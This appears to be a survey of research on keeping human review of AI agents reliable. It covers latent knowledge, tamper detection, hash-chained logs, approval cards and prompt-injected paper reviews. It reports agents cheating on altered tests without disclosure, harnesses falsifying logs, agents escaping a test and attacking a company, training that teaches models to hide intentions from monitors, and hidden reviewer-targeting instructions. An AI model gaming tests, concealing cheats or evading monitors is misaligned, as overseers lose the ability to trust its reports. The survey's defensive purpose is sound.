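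Some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of her beliefs. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent had switched error messages off, so her ratings show only the average value she gives to these two events. A reward that absurdly favours switching the messages off fits her ratings equally well if a penalty on the other event offsets it. In general, the developer cannot use her ratings to tell G from G + G′ if G′ averages to zero under every belief she might form. Where no such ambiguity exists, small errors in the developer's model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

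No reviewer holds beliefs about every possible sequence of events on a server, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the double charge is gone". They model the reviewer's rating as a sum over features, multiplying how strongly she believes each is present by how much she values it. Their example is an early experiment in which people watching a video of a simulated robot hand thought it had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows what the viewers believed, it can attribute their approval to grasping the ball rather than to hovering in front of it.

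This works only if her beliefs vary enough. If the shop's reviewer always believes "the tests pass" and "the charge is gone" together, her ratings show how much she values the two combined, but not how much she values each. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the linear span of her beliefs across all observations includes every combination of features that can occur. They also show that the developer can use a richer set of features than hers if hers can be translated from it, and they suggest adapting a large AI model for this purpose. The work is purely theoretical, and it is hard to see how a developer would check the translation.

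Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that hand-specified belief models do not carry over to open-ended tasks. They instead train a second model, the monitor, to read the full record and point out deception, while a third model, the verifier, checks each accusation. The agent's reward is its ordinary rating minus a penalty for every accusation the verifier confirms. In the log example, hiding a failure gains 0.9 in approval, so the penalty for each hidden failure has to exceed 0.9, or 1.8 if the monitor catches only half of them. Li and colleagues prove that honest behaviour is the only equilibrium if the penalty is large enough and the verifier's errors are small enough. Their method beat the best alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing test, but they tried it only on models with four to eight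 billion parameters. The method also assumes that the record the monitor reads is genuine.

### Asking the model what it knows

If the record may be false, the reviewer could ask the system itself. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train a model to report what it knows when the sensors may have been tampered with. Here, a model "knows" a fact if its predictions depend on that fact, whether or not it states it.

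*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of a vault that guards a diamond. An AI model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan of action, people rate the predicted videos, and a search picks a plan whose video looks good. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, and another might let the thief leave with the diamond while the camera goes on showing it. The two videos look the same. But a model that correctly predicts the picture from a tampered camera must somehow represent the tampering, so it already contains the information the raters lack.

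Christiano and colleagues recommend more cameras, but they expect a sufficiently capable system to find plans that fool those too. They propose adding a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People would train it on simple cases where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases they cannot follow.

This training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. The direct translator works out what the predictor's internal state implies and reports it in human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so training on examples they label correctly cannot separate them. If the diamond has been stolen but the video still shows it in place, the direct translator answers that it is gone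 and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

Labeling errors make the problem worse. If people mislabel 2% of the training cases in a predictable way, the human simulator can match every label, while the direct translator matches only 98%. Training then favors the human simulator, which reports what people would believe.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one that the system considers most probable. They also replace the human simulator with a more general evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would think true. Their two main results are:

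- If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system (one that earns the most reward possible under any change of conditions) is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between systems that perform equally well.

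The first result is close to true by definition, because the system is rewarded for agreeing with the evaluator and always maximises its reward. Real models do not always maximise reward. The second result is more useful, but it rules out only a guarantee of honesty and does not estimate how likely a dishonest system is. It still allows for methods that examine the model's internals or otherwise favour honest systems, though Friedl and colleagues do not propose one.

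Much of the disagreement is therefore about which of the two reporters training tends to produce when both fit the data. One reason for optimism is that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and translating knowledge the model already has may be simpler than simulating a person. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some, but not all, of the weaker model's mistakes. However, systematic errors such as a preference for agreement are also simple patterns, so a network may learn them too.

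Researchers have also tried to reward signs of honesty directly. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to favour reporters whose answers vary more, since a direct translator has more information to draw on than a human simulator. But a human simulator can produce the same variety by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories a person would find plausible.

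Harris and colleagues told the model during training how reliable each evaluator was, then asked it to answer for a better evaluator than any in training. They tested this on one-digit addition problems, with a reward that favoured agreeing with the user. Models trained without this information wrongly accepted 47.9% of incorrect answers, while models trained with it accepted 21.6%. The second figure is an average over nine training runs, and the method worked in six of them and failed in three. The experiment shows that a model can learn to use information about evaluator reliability, but because people can easily check one-digit sums, it provides little evidence about facts that no evaluator can see.

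Auditors have had some success uncovering knowledge that researchers had planted in models. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as that the user was a woman, while denying that they knew it. Many of their techniques helped an AI auditor guess the secret, and the most effective ones did not need access to the model's internals. In a real audit, however, the auditor may not know that there is a secret to look for.

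### Detecting tampered measurements

A more modest goal is to detect whether something has interfered with the measurements, without needing the model to explain what happened. A post from the Alignment Research Center describes two hopes for doing this. Other sensors or experiments might expose the tampering, and hidden tampering might resemble tampering people can see. The post also gives counterexamples to the approaches built on these hopes.

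*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets for testing whether a detector can identify falsified measurements. Each has a trusted part, in which every measurement is correct, and an untrusted part, in which some cases pass every measurement although the desired outcome did not happen. A detector can use the trusted cases and all the measurements, but has no labels showing which untrusted cases are fake. One method trains a probe on cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests that some were tampered with, and then looks for similar internal activity in cases where every measurement came out well.

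Results depended heavily on the dataset. Four methods beat the simple baselines on short programs that might remove a diamond from a simulated vault. The probe for disagreement did best on stories about an AI system that might deceive its auditors, but it was still far from perfect. None of the new methods beat the baselines on the fourth dataset, where the detector had to tell correct programs from incorrect ones that passed their tests. This result is discouraging because Roger and colleagues considered that dataset the closest of the four to a problem developers would soon face.

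Later results on detecting unusual internal activity were similarly uneven. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. They trained detectors on easy, correct cases and tested them on harder ones. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a faulty case as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. One detector averaged 0.94 on one model but 0.79 on another, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. Using more names usually made detection harder, which suggests that the detectors had partly been recognising the names rather than the faulty reasoning.

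Even a good detector can overwhelm a reviewer with false alarms when tampering is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of tampered cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 1% of cases involve tampering, only about one flag in twelve is correct, and a reviewer who learns this from experience may start to dismiss every flag.

Tampering can also accumulate. Some agents now rewrite their own harness, the software that runs their tools and tests. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that each version inherits the changes made by the last, so one corrupted measurement can persist and others can build on it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from the independent evaluator METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that agents in a real incident had made small falsifications in about 7% of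 the evaluated transcripts. Tamper-evident logs, which make later changes detectable, address part of this problem.

### Explanations from the system under review

A model's explanation of its own work can contain information that isn't in any log. But the explanation is also an output of the system under review, so training on approval shapes it too. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led to the output it explains. A fluent, detailed explanation may still be unfaithful, and a reviewer usually has nothing to compare it with.

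The same is true of chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, though it can still be useful evidence. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) cites earlier research in which a monitor that read a coding model's reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions and outputs. But when the researchers trained the model too hard against the monitor, it learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning and went on cheating. The reasoning had been informative partly because nobody was rewarding the model for how that reasoning looked.

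Ghosh measured how often agents tell users that they cheated. He gave three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models programming tasks with altered tests that no correct program could pass, so any pass was a cheat. The agents cheated 55 times, each time by writing code to fit the faulty test. While working, Sonnet and Opus mentioned this in none of their 52 cheats, and Haiku mentioned it in two of its three. When Ghosh then asked for a final report on what they had changed and why, the agents disclosed the cheat in all 55 cases.

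The agents had disclosed almost none of their cheating before they were asked, but a single question led them to disclose it fully, which is good news for reviewers. Sonnet and Opus had mostly written no text while working, so they had omitted the cheating rather than made false statements about it. However, the study covers only visible text, because the record did not include the models' hidden reasoning. The cheats were also simple, and the agents had no evident reason to conceal them once asked.

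The results also depend on what counts as disclosure. In a pilot with a much smaller model, nine runs appeared from the record alone to have falsely claimed success. Ghosh counted all nine as disclosed because the agent had mentioned editing the test that it could not pass. In at least one of them, the agent described the edit as fixing a typo, which a hurried reviewer would probably take for routine maintenance.

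Training could also undo the good result. If a reviewer rejects every cheat that an agent admits to and approves most of those it keeps quiet about, training rewards the agent for staying silent, as with the visible error and the clean log. Developers can instead reward confessions separately from the work, an approach that Li and colleagues discuss, but it depends on the model recognising its own faults.

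## Protecting the record that reviewers see

The reviewer at the online shop can reason well about a log and still reach the wrong verdict if the log itself is wrong. She needs four things from it:

- It is complete. If the agent opened the password file, the log has an entry for that.
- Each entry comes from where it claims. The test server wrote the test results, not the agent.
- The entries keep their order. An approval given after an action does not appear before it.
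- Her screen shows what the log contains, and her approval applies to exactly that.

Digital signatures help show where an entry came from. The test server signs its results with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signer held the secret one. If the agent can use the secret key too, a signature no longer shows that the result came from the server. A hash chain preserves the order of entries and shows whether any have been edited since they were recorded.

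### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. With a good one, such as SHA-256, changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. A hash chain gives each log entry eᵢ a fingerprint hᵢ that covers the entry and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and h₀ is an agreed starting value. The logger regularly deposits the latest fingerprint with an outside party.

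Suppose the shop agent's log has three entries: 6 files edited, 2 tests failed, and 1 approval request sent. Instead of SHA-256, we use a toy rule that can be worked out by hand. Starting from 5, we multiply the previous fingerprint by 10, add the number in the entry, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. Someone later changes the second entry to "0 tests failed".

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
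|---|---|---|
| 6 files edited | 56 | 56 |
| 2 tests failed (edited to 0) | 562 → 77 | 560 → 75 |
| 1 approval request sent | 771 → 92 | 751 → 72 |

If the editor leaves the stored fingerprints alone, a checker computes 75 where the log has 77 and finds the edit immediately. If the editor also recalculates every later fingerprint, the log is consistent with itself, and the checker can detect the change only by comparing the last fingerprint with the outside copy, 92. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, lets operators fetch the latest fingerprint for this purpose, because someone with enough access could otherwise rewrite its whole log undetected.

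Removing the newest entries is even easier. If someone deletes the third entry, the log ends at 77 and every remaining link is intact. The outside copy reveals the deletion only if somebody stored it after that entry was written, so new entries are unprotected until the next fingerprint is sent out.

### Limiting the damage of a break-in

A second technique protects entries that have no outside copy yet. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee introduced forward integrity in a 1997 technical report: someone who steals the logger's current key should not be able to alter earlier entries undetected. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, developed the idea and applied it to access logs. The logger attaches a tag to each entry that only a holder of the current key can compute. It then derives the next key with a one-way function and deletes the old one:

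tᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, eᵢ), then Kᵢ₊₁ = F(Kᵢ), then delete Kᵢ

MAC stands for message authentication code, the procedure that makes the tag. A verifier who stored K₁ somewhere safe can derive every later key and check every tag. An intruder who breaks in while K₃ is in use can forge the third entry and everything after it, but cannot compute K₂ from K₃, and so cannot change or remove "2 tests failed" without the verifier detecting it.

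*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) gives a method that needs little computation and also makes the earlier entries unreadable to the intruder. With a shared secret, whoever can verify the log can also forge it. According to *VCT* (2026), a paper on verifiable transcripts of AI conversations, a later system called Logcrypt reduces the dependence on a shared secret by allowing public verification. Logs also need a separate defence against the removal of recent entries. Nitro, the system in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), keeps an encrypted running tag that reflects the latest contents of the log, and needs only 48 bytes of secret material per processor core.

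All of these methods assume that the logger was trustworthy until the break-in. That is reasonable for a server that an outside attacker compromises after logging has begun, but not for a log that the agent's own software has written from the start.

### Two designs for AI agents

Two designs from September 2026 apply these methods to agents. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a prototype that stores eight things about each action:

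1. the action the model proposed
2. the rules that software checked it against, and the results
3. any human approval, including the prompt the person saw
4. the command that actually ran
5. what changed as a result
6. the documents and earlier outputs the agent relied on
7. the versions of the software involved
8. which other agent, if any, asked for the action

The recorder links the events in a hash chain and groups them into batches. Within each batch, it hashes the events' fingerprints in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. This Merkle tree lets an auditor check one event in a batch of 100, for example, with about seven other fingerprints instead of the whole batch. The recorder then hashes the batch's fingerprint, Mₜ, together with the previously published fingerprint, Rₜ₋₁, to get Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁). It publishes Rₜ on a public blockchain, a ledger that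 many computers maintain jointly, while the contents of the events stay private.

Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected that publishing 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event a second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of activity unpublished.

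They also tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of these positions but missed those at the last entry. Adding the Merkle tree exposed those too. Only publication exposed a forked log, where different people receive different versions of the same history. These tests used synthetic events, and the speed test added just 38 events from real coding agents. The tests did not cover actions that never reached the recorder, which Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude from their goals.

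Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes a similar design without building it or measuring anything. The system would record messages between agents, requests to people, people's decisions, and agents' tool use, but publish only fingerprints of these records. It could publish fingerprints of routine messages in batches, but might need to publish those of approvals, data transfers and privilege changes immediately. Brömme proposed the design in response to the incident in which agents falsified some of their transcripts.

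The paper's most useful point is that a fingerprint on a blockchain shows that a document existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but not who wrote it or whether other documents are missing. The fingerprint's position on the blockchain does not establish the order of events either, because fees and network delays affect when each fingerprint arrives. Brömme therefore wants a separate controller to number events as they come in. The Flight Recorder also numbers events, and it marks those that ran at the same time, because a recorder may not receive events in the order they happened.

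### A sealed record can still be false

These methods can show that nobody changed a record after it was captured, but not that the record was true when captured. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving one coding agent's harness a hash chain over its own log, then making the harness record its runs falsely. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the chain verified on all 28.

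Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why a better seal would not have helped. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. The agent may have sent two approved emails and logged both, or it may also have sent an unapproved third and left it out of the log. The log, its signatures and fingerprints are identical in both cases, so any rule that reads only these must give the same verdict in both. Since "supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, the only safe verdict is that the claim cannot be decided from these records.

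Records can also be incomplete when no one has tampered with them. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, 28 times as released. In 19 of those runs, its log omitted some of the model's tool calls but still looked complete. They examined 16 agent frameworks and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Reviewers cannot reliably detect altered logs by reading them carefully. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 logs and showed the altered and original copies to three AI models and a panel of people. The best model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. The human panel, with three people voting on each copy, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Dai and colleagues had revised these small alterations until a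 strong model could not detect them, so cruder ones would be easier to detect.

### Recording from outside

Reviewers therefore need a record that the agent's software did not write. Dai and colleagues kept one at two points that the harness could not avoid. A separate program logged every message between the harness and the model, and another logged every process that started and every file that changed. Software then compared this record with the harness's own log. Anything found only in the independent record was an omission from the harness's log, and anything found only in the harness's log was a fabrication or an alteration.

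This worked far better than reading. It caught all 28 falsified records that had passed the hash-chain test. On a later set of logs, with every rule fixed before the logs existed, it found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, though it found real gaps in 15 of them. An AI attacker that knew the rules got 35 of 100 fabrications past the original check. After a one-line fix, the check caught all 50 attempts in the attacker's second round.

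The messages to the model and the record of processes both matter. If the harness gives the model the same false test result that it writes in the log, the messages contain the falsehood too. Dai and colleagues tested this case, and the record of processes exposed the falsehood in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to falsify.

The ledger needs 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checks, although Dai and colleagues used 2.78 times as much because they kept every rewrite of some files. Each log format needs its own rules. On an earlier set, the check flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs before Dai and colleagues extended the list of exceptions. The operator also has to block every other route to the model, or the agent can act without being recorded.

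A recorder that sits outside the agent can still lose entries when a database crashes. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studies a system that decides whether an agent may use a tool. To prevent such losses, the system saves each decision before returning it. Across 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests, every decision it returned was in the record. When Shaw let the database confirm entries before writing them to disk, seven decisions disappeared in five runs, yet every hash chain still passed verification.

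This rule makes the system slower and less available. Saving the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and on a laptop one customer's agents could get about 58 decisions a second before responses became slow. If the record is unavailable, a strict system has to refuse the action. Reviewers also have to read such a record carefully, because it lists permissions rather than actions. In Shaw's tests, 287 decisions went into the record although the client never received an answer, so an action recorded as allowed was not always carried out.

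### A second source, a second run, and secure hardware

An operator who controls both the agent's log and the outside ledger can falsify both, so some evidence should come from a party with no stake in the verdict. Companies that host models can sometimes provide such evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched the researchers' ledger exactly. For the shop, a payment company's records could show whether customers stopped paying twice.

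Zhao gives an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approved every external email with an attachment in March. The agent writes one log, an authorisation server records approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries. If the approval record is complete, one delivered email without a matching approval contradicts the claim, while supporting the claim requires the auditor to match every delivery to an approval. If the gateway has four emails and the agent's valid log has three, the claim stays undecided until someone finds out who sent the fourth. Zhao gives no cost figures, but the firm would have to send every email through the gateway, keep the records consistent enough to match, and protect another copy of personal data. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but, as Zhao points out, does not specify which records would settle such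 a claim.

Rerunning the work removes the need to know who wrote the log. The shop's own server can take the exact version of the code under review, run the tests in a clean environment, and ignore the agent's report of the results. This requires running the tests again and keeping the environment fixed. Rerunning does not work for everything, because an agent's session may go differently the second time, and nobody should repeat a payment to check that it happened.

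A rerun also repeats any flaw in the test. Zhao reran a benchmark for finding agents with excessive permissions and reproduced its output exactly. But on one of the benchmark's six data sources, a rule that used only the order of items earned a perfect score. The score was genuine, but it reflected how the data was built. For the same reason, rerunning tests that the agent wrote proves less than running tests it has never seen.

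The fourth option is hardware that attests what ran. A protected area of the processor computes and signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, which an outsider can compare with the fingerprint of a published version. If the program is the gateway that carries out the agent's actions, the outsider no longer has to trust the operator's word that the recording was switched on. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this to future work, as does Brömme, so neither says what it would take to run. Somebody would at least have to publish and check a new fingerprint whenever the gateway changes, and everyone would have to trust the hardware's maker. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a stolen signing key or a route around the protected area would still defeat attestation. Attestation also doesn't show that the program works properly.

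Rerunning the tests is the obvious first step for the shop, because it takes little effort and gives the reviewer the information they need most. It would not reveal that the agent had read the password file, which can only be detected by recording the agent's actions from outside.

### Approving exactly what will happen

Even a perfect log is of little use if the approval prompt describes a different action. In many systems the agent writes that prompt, so the reviewer approves the agent's description of the action, not the action itself. European payment rules address a similar problem by linking a customer's payment code to the amount and payee shown on the screen, so that changing either makes the code invalid.

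Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply the principle to agents:

1. A gateway outside the agent's reach puts the proposed action into a fixed form, including every recipient, amount and file.
2. The gateway builds the approval card from that form. The agent's own explanation may appear, but in a box marked as untrusted.
3. The user's phone signs a fingerprint of the action.
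4. The gateway carries out only the stored action, once, before the approval expires.

Any change to the action changes its fingerprint and requires a new approval. In eight agent frameworks, Kodathala and colleagues were able to measure whether an action could change after the user had approved it, and in four of them it could.

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as automated approvers. In one test, an agent emailed a report to the user's boss but added a recipient that its description left out. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description, but refused it when shown a card built from the real action. Across all the tests, the card raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30% to 98%. It also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials.

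Web browsers need an extra check because a page can change while the user is deciding whether to approve an action. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser that reads the pending action from the form itself, shows it on a card in a part of the window that the page cannot alter, and checks it again just before sending. On a benchmark of 24 scenarios, the attack success rate fell from at least 68% to zero with every model tested. Agents finished 78% of the legitimate tasks, and the card wrongly blocked none.

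Neither study tested people; Kodathala and colleagues used language models and simulated approvers, and Irshad and colleagues also simulated their approvers. An approver that always compares the card with the task is more careful than a tired person would be. Anthropic's testers usually approved the planted command even though it was not disguised, so an accurate card will not protect someone who has stopped reading. When an agent flooded Kodathala and colleagues' simulated human approver with requests, it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

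Faithful display is still worth having because it takes little effort and prevents a class of false approvals. For code, many of the tools already exist. Version-control systems give every version a fingerprint, so the shop can attach the reviewer's approval to one version and cancel it if anyone changes the code afterwards.

### The same facts, presented differently

Even when a record is accurate and faithfully displayed, the material around it can change the verdict. In *Same Facts, Different Decision* (November 2026), Wang, Chi and Jiang studied whether comments from outsiders could change a correct decision without adding any facts. They used AI models that return only a probability, a choice or a score, which software can act on directly. The comments could reinterpret the record or argue for another reading of the question, and the system labelled each one as external.

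Comments led the main model, Jev, to reverse 75 of its 216 correct decisions (34.7%). A separate AI model checked the comments and confirmed that 65 of these reversals involved no new facts or other forbidden content. Jev was most vulnerable on questions about long stories, where it reversed 66% of its correct decisions, compared with 22% on yes-or-no questions about short passages. Five other models reversed between 47% and 67% of their correct decisions. The comments were visible and contained no instructions, unlike hidden text that tells an AI tool what to do.

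Wang and colleagues' defence, the Provenance Gate, ignores what the comments contain and looks only at who wrote them. Let s be the original record, A the additions from authorised sources, and U everything else. The application normally acts on the model's decision from all three, M(s, A, U). The gate instead returns

d = M(s, A)

and reports an attempted manipulation if the two decisions differ. Wang and colleagues prove that no wording of U can change the gate's output. The proof is short, because U is never part of the input that produces d. It assumes that the model gives the same answer to the same input and that the source labels are correct. A comment that somebody has slipped into the original record would pass straight through.

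The gate blocked all 75 successful attacks when Wang and colleagues replayed them. Defences that told the model to discount the comments, or marked them as suspect, blocked 41% to 57%. With one exception, these defences became roughly half as effective once the attacker adapted. The gate needs at most one extra query. It needs none when there are no authorised additions, because the application already has the decision it made before the comments arrived.

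The larger drawback is that the gate also excludes correct information from outsiders. If a customer points out a real mistake, an authorised person has to confirm it before it can count. The gate also relies on the model to judge whether an authorised addition changes the facts or tries to change the decision rule, and weak models do this badly. The smallest one held back 45.5% of legitimate updates, while Jev held back none.

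The study did not test human reviewers, and the defence does not transfer to them directly, because a person cannot forget comments she has read, while a model can answer again without them. A project could approximate the defence by having the reviewer give a verdict based on the authenticated record before she opens the discussion, or by giving a second reviewer only the record. Either would take a person longer than an extra query takes a model.

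## AI tools that screen and summarise for the reviewer

Even an authentic record may be too long for anyone to read. METR and Redwood Research faced this problem in 2026, when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to 10,000 typical novels. The investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in computing credits.

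Some of these AI analysts adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. One failed to clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. Another thought even that account might be too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was in fact an unauthorised message board where the agents had been plotting.

An AI tool that screens or summarises a record therefore gives an adversary something new to attack. The tool reads material that the adversary wrote, and the reviewer sees only the tool's output. She would probably have seen through the board's approval if she had read the transcript, but she can't if the summary just describes the action as authorised.

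### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

The best measurements of this problem come from scientific peer review, because thousands of papers have human scores and decisions for comparison. Some conferences now use AI in reviewing, since submissions have grown faster than the number of reviewers. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, hidden instructions aimed at AI reviewers have already appeared in public manuscripts.

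In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) added such instructions to 100 papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had five AI models review them. The average rating rose from 5.72 to 7.33 out of 10. The increase ranged from 0.31 points for a model built to review papers to 4.26 points for a version of Google's Gemini. Most of these models are now old, but newer ones were vulnerable too. When Xin and colleagues trained an attack against one reviewing model and tried it on others, Gemini 3 Flash Preview's false acceptance rate rose from 19.9% to 84.1% and GPT-5.4's from 32.7% to 51.6%.

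A conference can look for hidden text by turning each page into an image, using software to read the visible words, and checking whether the text extracted from the file contains any others. Text that only a machine can read has few legitimate uses, such as image descriptions for blind readers, so this check should raise few false alarms. But it does not catch visible instructions or manipulated figures. Figures need a separate check because an AI reviewer that reads images can respond to changes too slight for people to notice.

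The conference can also tell the AI to treat the submission as data and never as instructions. Ordinary software can enforce this rule, but a language model receives its instructions and the paper as one stream of text, so nothing guarantees that it will follow the rule. In Xin and colleagues' tests, adding it reduced false acceptances under attack only from 48.3% to 43.6%. Restricting what the tool can do is more reliable. If it can only return a score and comments, a hidden instruction cannot make it send an email or accept the paper, though it can still change the score. Wang and colleagues' Provenance Gate went further by excluding outsiders' text from the decision, but this would not work for peer review, where the decision has to be based on the submitted paper.

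Xin and colleagues also tried filtering out suspicious papers with a detector called PromptGuard 2, which checked each part of a paper separately. The system rejected a paper if any part looked like an attack. False acceptances fell to 10.6%, but the system also rejected 88.1% of the papers that deserved acceptance.

### Training against attacks

SafeReview trains an attacker and a defender together:

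1. The attacker, a small language model, writes text to insert into a paper. Its reward is the resulting rise in the score, r = s_attacked − s_original.
2. The improved attacker writes a fresh insertion for every training paper.
3. The defender, which is the reviewing model, reviews each paper with and without the insertion. It then learns to prefer its original review even when the insertion is present.
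4. The attacker trains against the improved defender, and the cycle repeats.

Xin and colleagues trained the defender on 500 papers from one conference and tested it on 1,286 from another. They compared it with a model trained on a single round of attacks. The table gives the share of papers deserving rejection that each version accepted:

| Attacker | No defence | One round of training | SafeReview |
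|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | 48.3% | 40.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 56.4% | 46.6% | 45.3% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 42.6% | 40.6% | 37.0% |

Without any attack, the original model wrongly accepted 30.1% of these papers. SafeReview therefore removed only about half of the increase in wrong acceptances caused by the attacks (between 42% and 55%, depending on the attacker), and with both Qwen attackers most of this improvement came from the first round of training. The extra rounds made more difference to the ranking of papers. Against the smaller Qwen attacker, they raised the correlation with the true scores from 0.343 to 0.409. Training did not make the model worse at reviewing ordinary papers, and the trained model wrongly rejected fewer of them (36.7%, down from 45.9%).

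This is a real improvement, but a 38% false acceptance rate is still far from a guarantee of soundness. The method also needs access to the reviewing model's weights, which a conference using a commercial model usually doesn't have. Xin and colleagues tested it only on computer-science papers and on insertions that read like instructions.

Near-identical scores across repeated AI reviews may be a reason to look at a paper more closely, and checking for them needs no training. In the same study, the model reviewed each paper four times, and its scores normally differed. In 140 cases where the defence worked, the attack had reduced the standard deviation of the undefended model's scores from 0.88 to 0.09.

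### Persuasion with nothing to remove

None of these measures stops a paper that earns a high score through its presentation alone. Such a paper has no hidden text that a comparison could reveal and no instructions for the model to ignore. Training does not help much either. SafeReview learns what an honest review looks like from a copy of the paper without the attack, and no such copy exists if the persuasion runs through the whole paper.

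Xin and colleagues cite research by Baumann and colleagues in which changes of style alone raised a paper's score from AI reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* points out that a higher score for the same scientific content shows that the reviewer is sensitive to presentation, but does not by itself distinguish manipulation from clearer writing. Clear writing deserves some credit, and a defence that marked down confident prose would also penalise honest authors.

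The same problem arises at the online shop if its reviewer uses a separate AI tool to condense the coding agent's log and summary. The agent can describe the passing tests at length and mention the untested cases briefly without breaking any rule, and the tool may well reproduce that emphasis.

### Findings that a person can trace

Reviewers can partly protect themselves by ignoring the tool's overall assessment and asking for findings they can trace to the source. They can't quickly check a score of 7, but if the tool reports that a paper never compares its method with a simpler one and points to the results table, they can check the table. A persuasive paper may still bias the tool in its favour, but the tool then has to cite passages that support its favourable findings, and reviewers can read those passages themselves.

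Citations only help the reviewer check what the tool reports. If the tool overlooks a fatal flaw, there is no citation to check. A fixed list of requirements partly solves this, because the tool has to give a verdict and evidence for every item, so the reviewer can see when a citation is missing.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) tested a tool of this kind for courts. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year in debt cases. The requests average 55 pages, and the court's attorneys have about four minutes to check each one. Worledge and colleagues examined 188 cases in which the court had granted the request and found that 4% had defects serious enough that it should have refused.

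For each legal requirement, the tool retrieves relevant pages and extracts quotations and tables. Software then searches for each extract in the original filing, discards any it cannot find, and replaces the rest with text copied from the file. The model writes its recommendation only after this check, using the remaining extracts, because a model that writes its conclusion first can then select quotations to fit it.

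Sixty-six law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Those with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students had judged correctly. The gains were largest where students had to search through pages for a date, a balance or an address.

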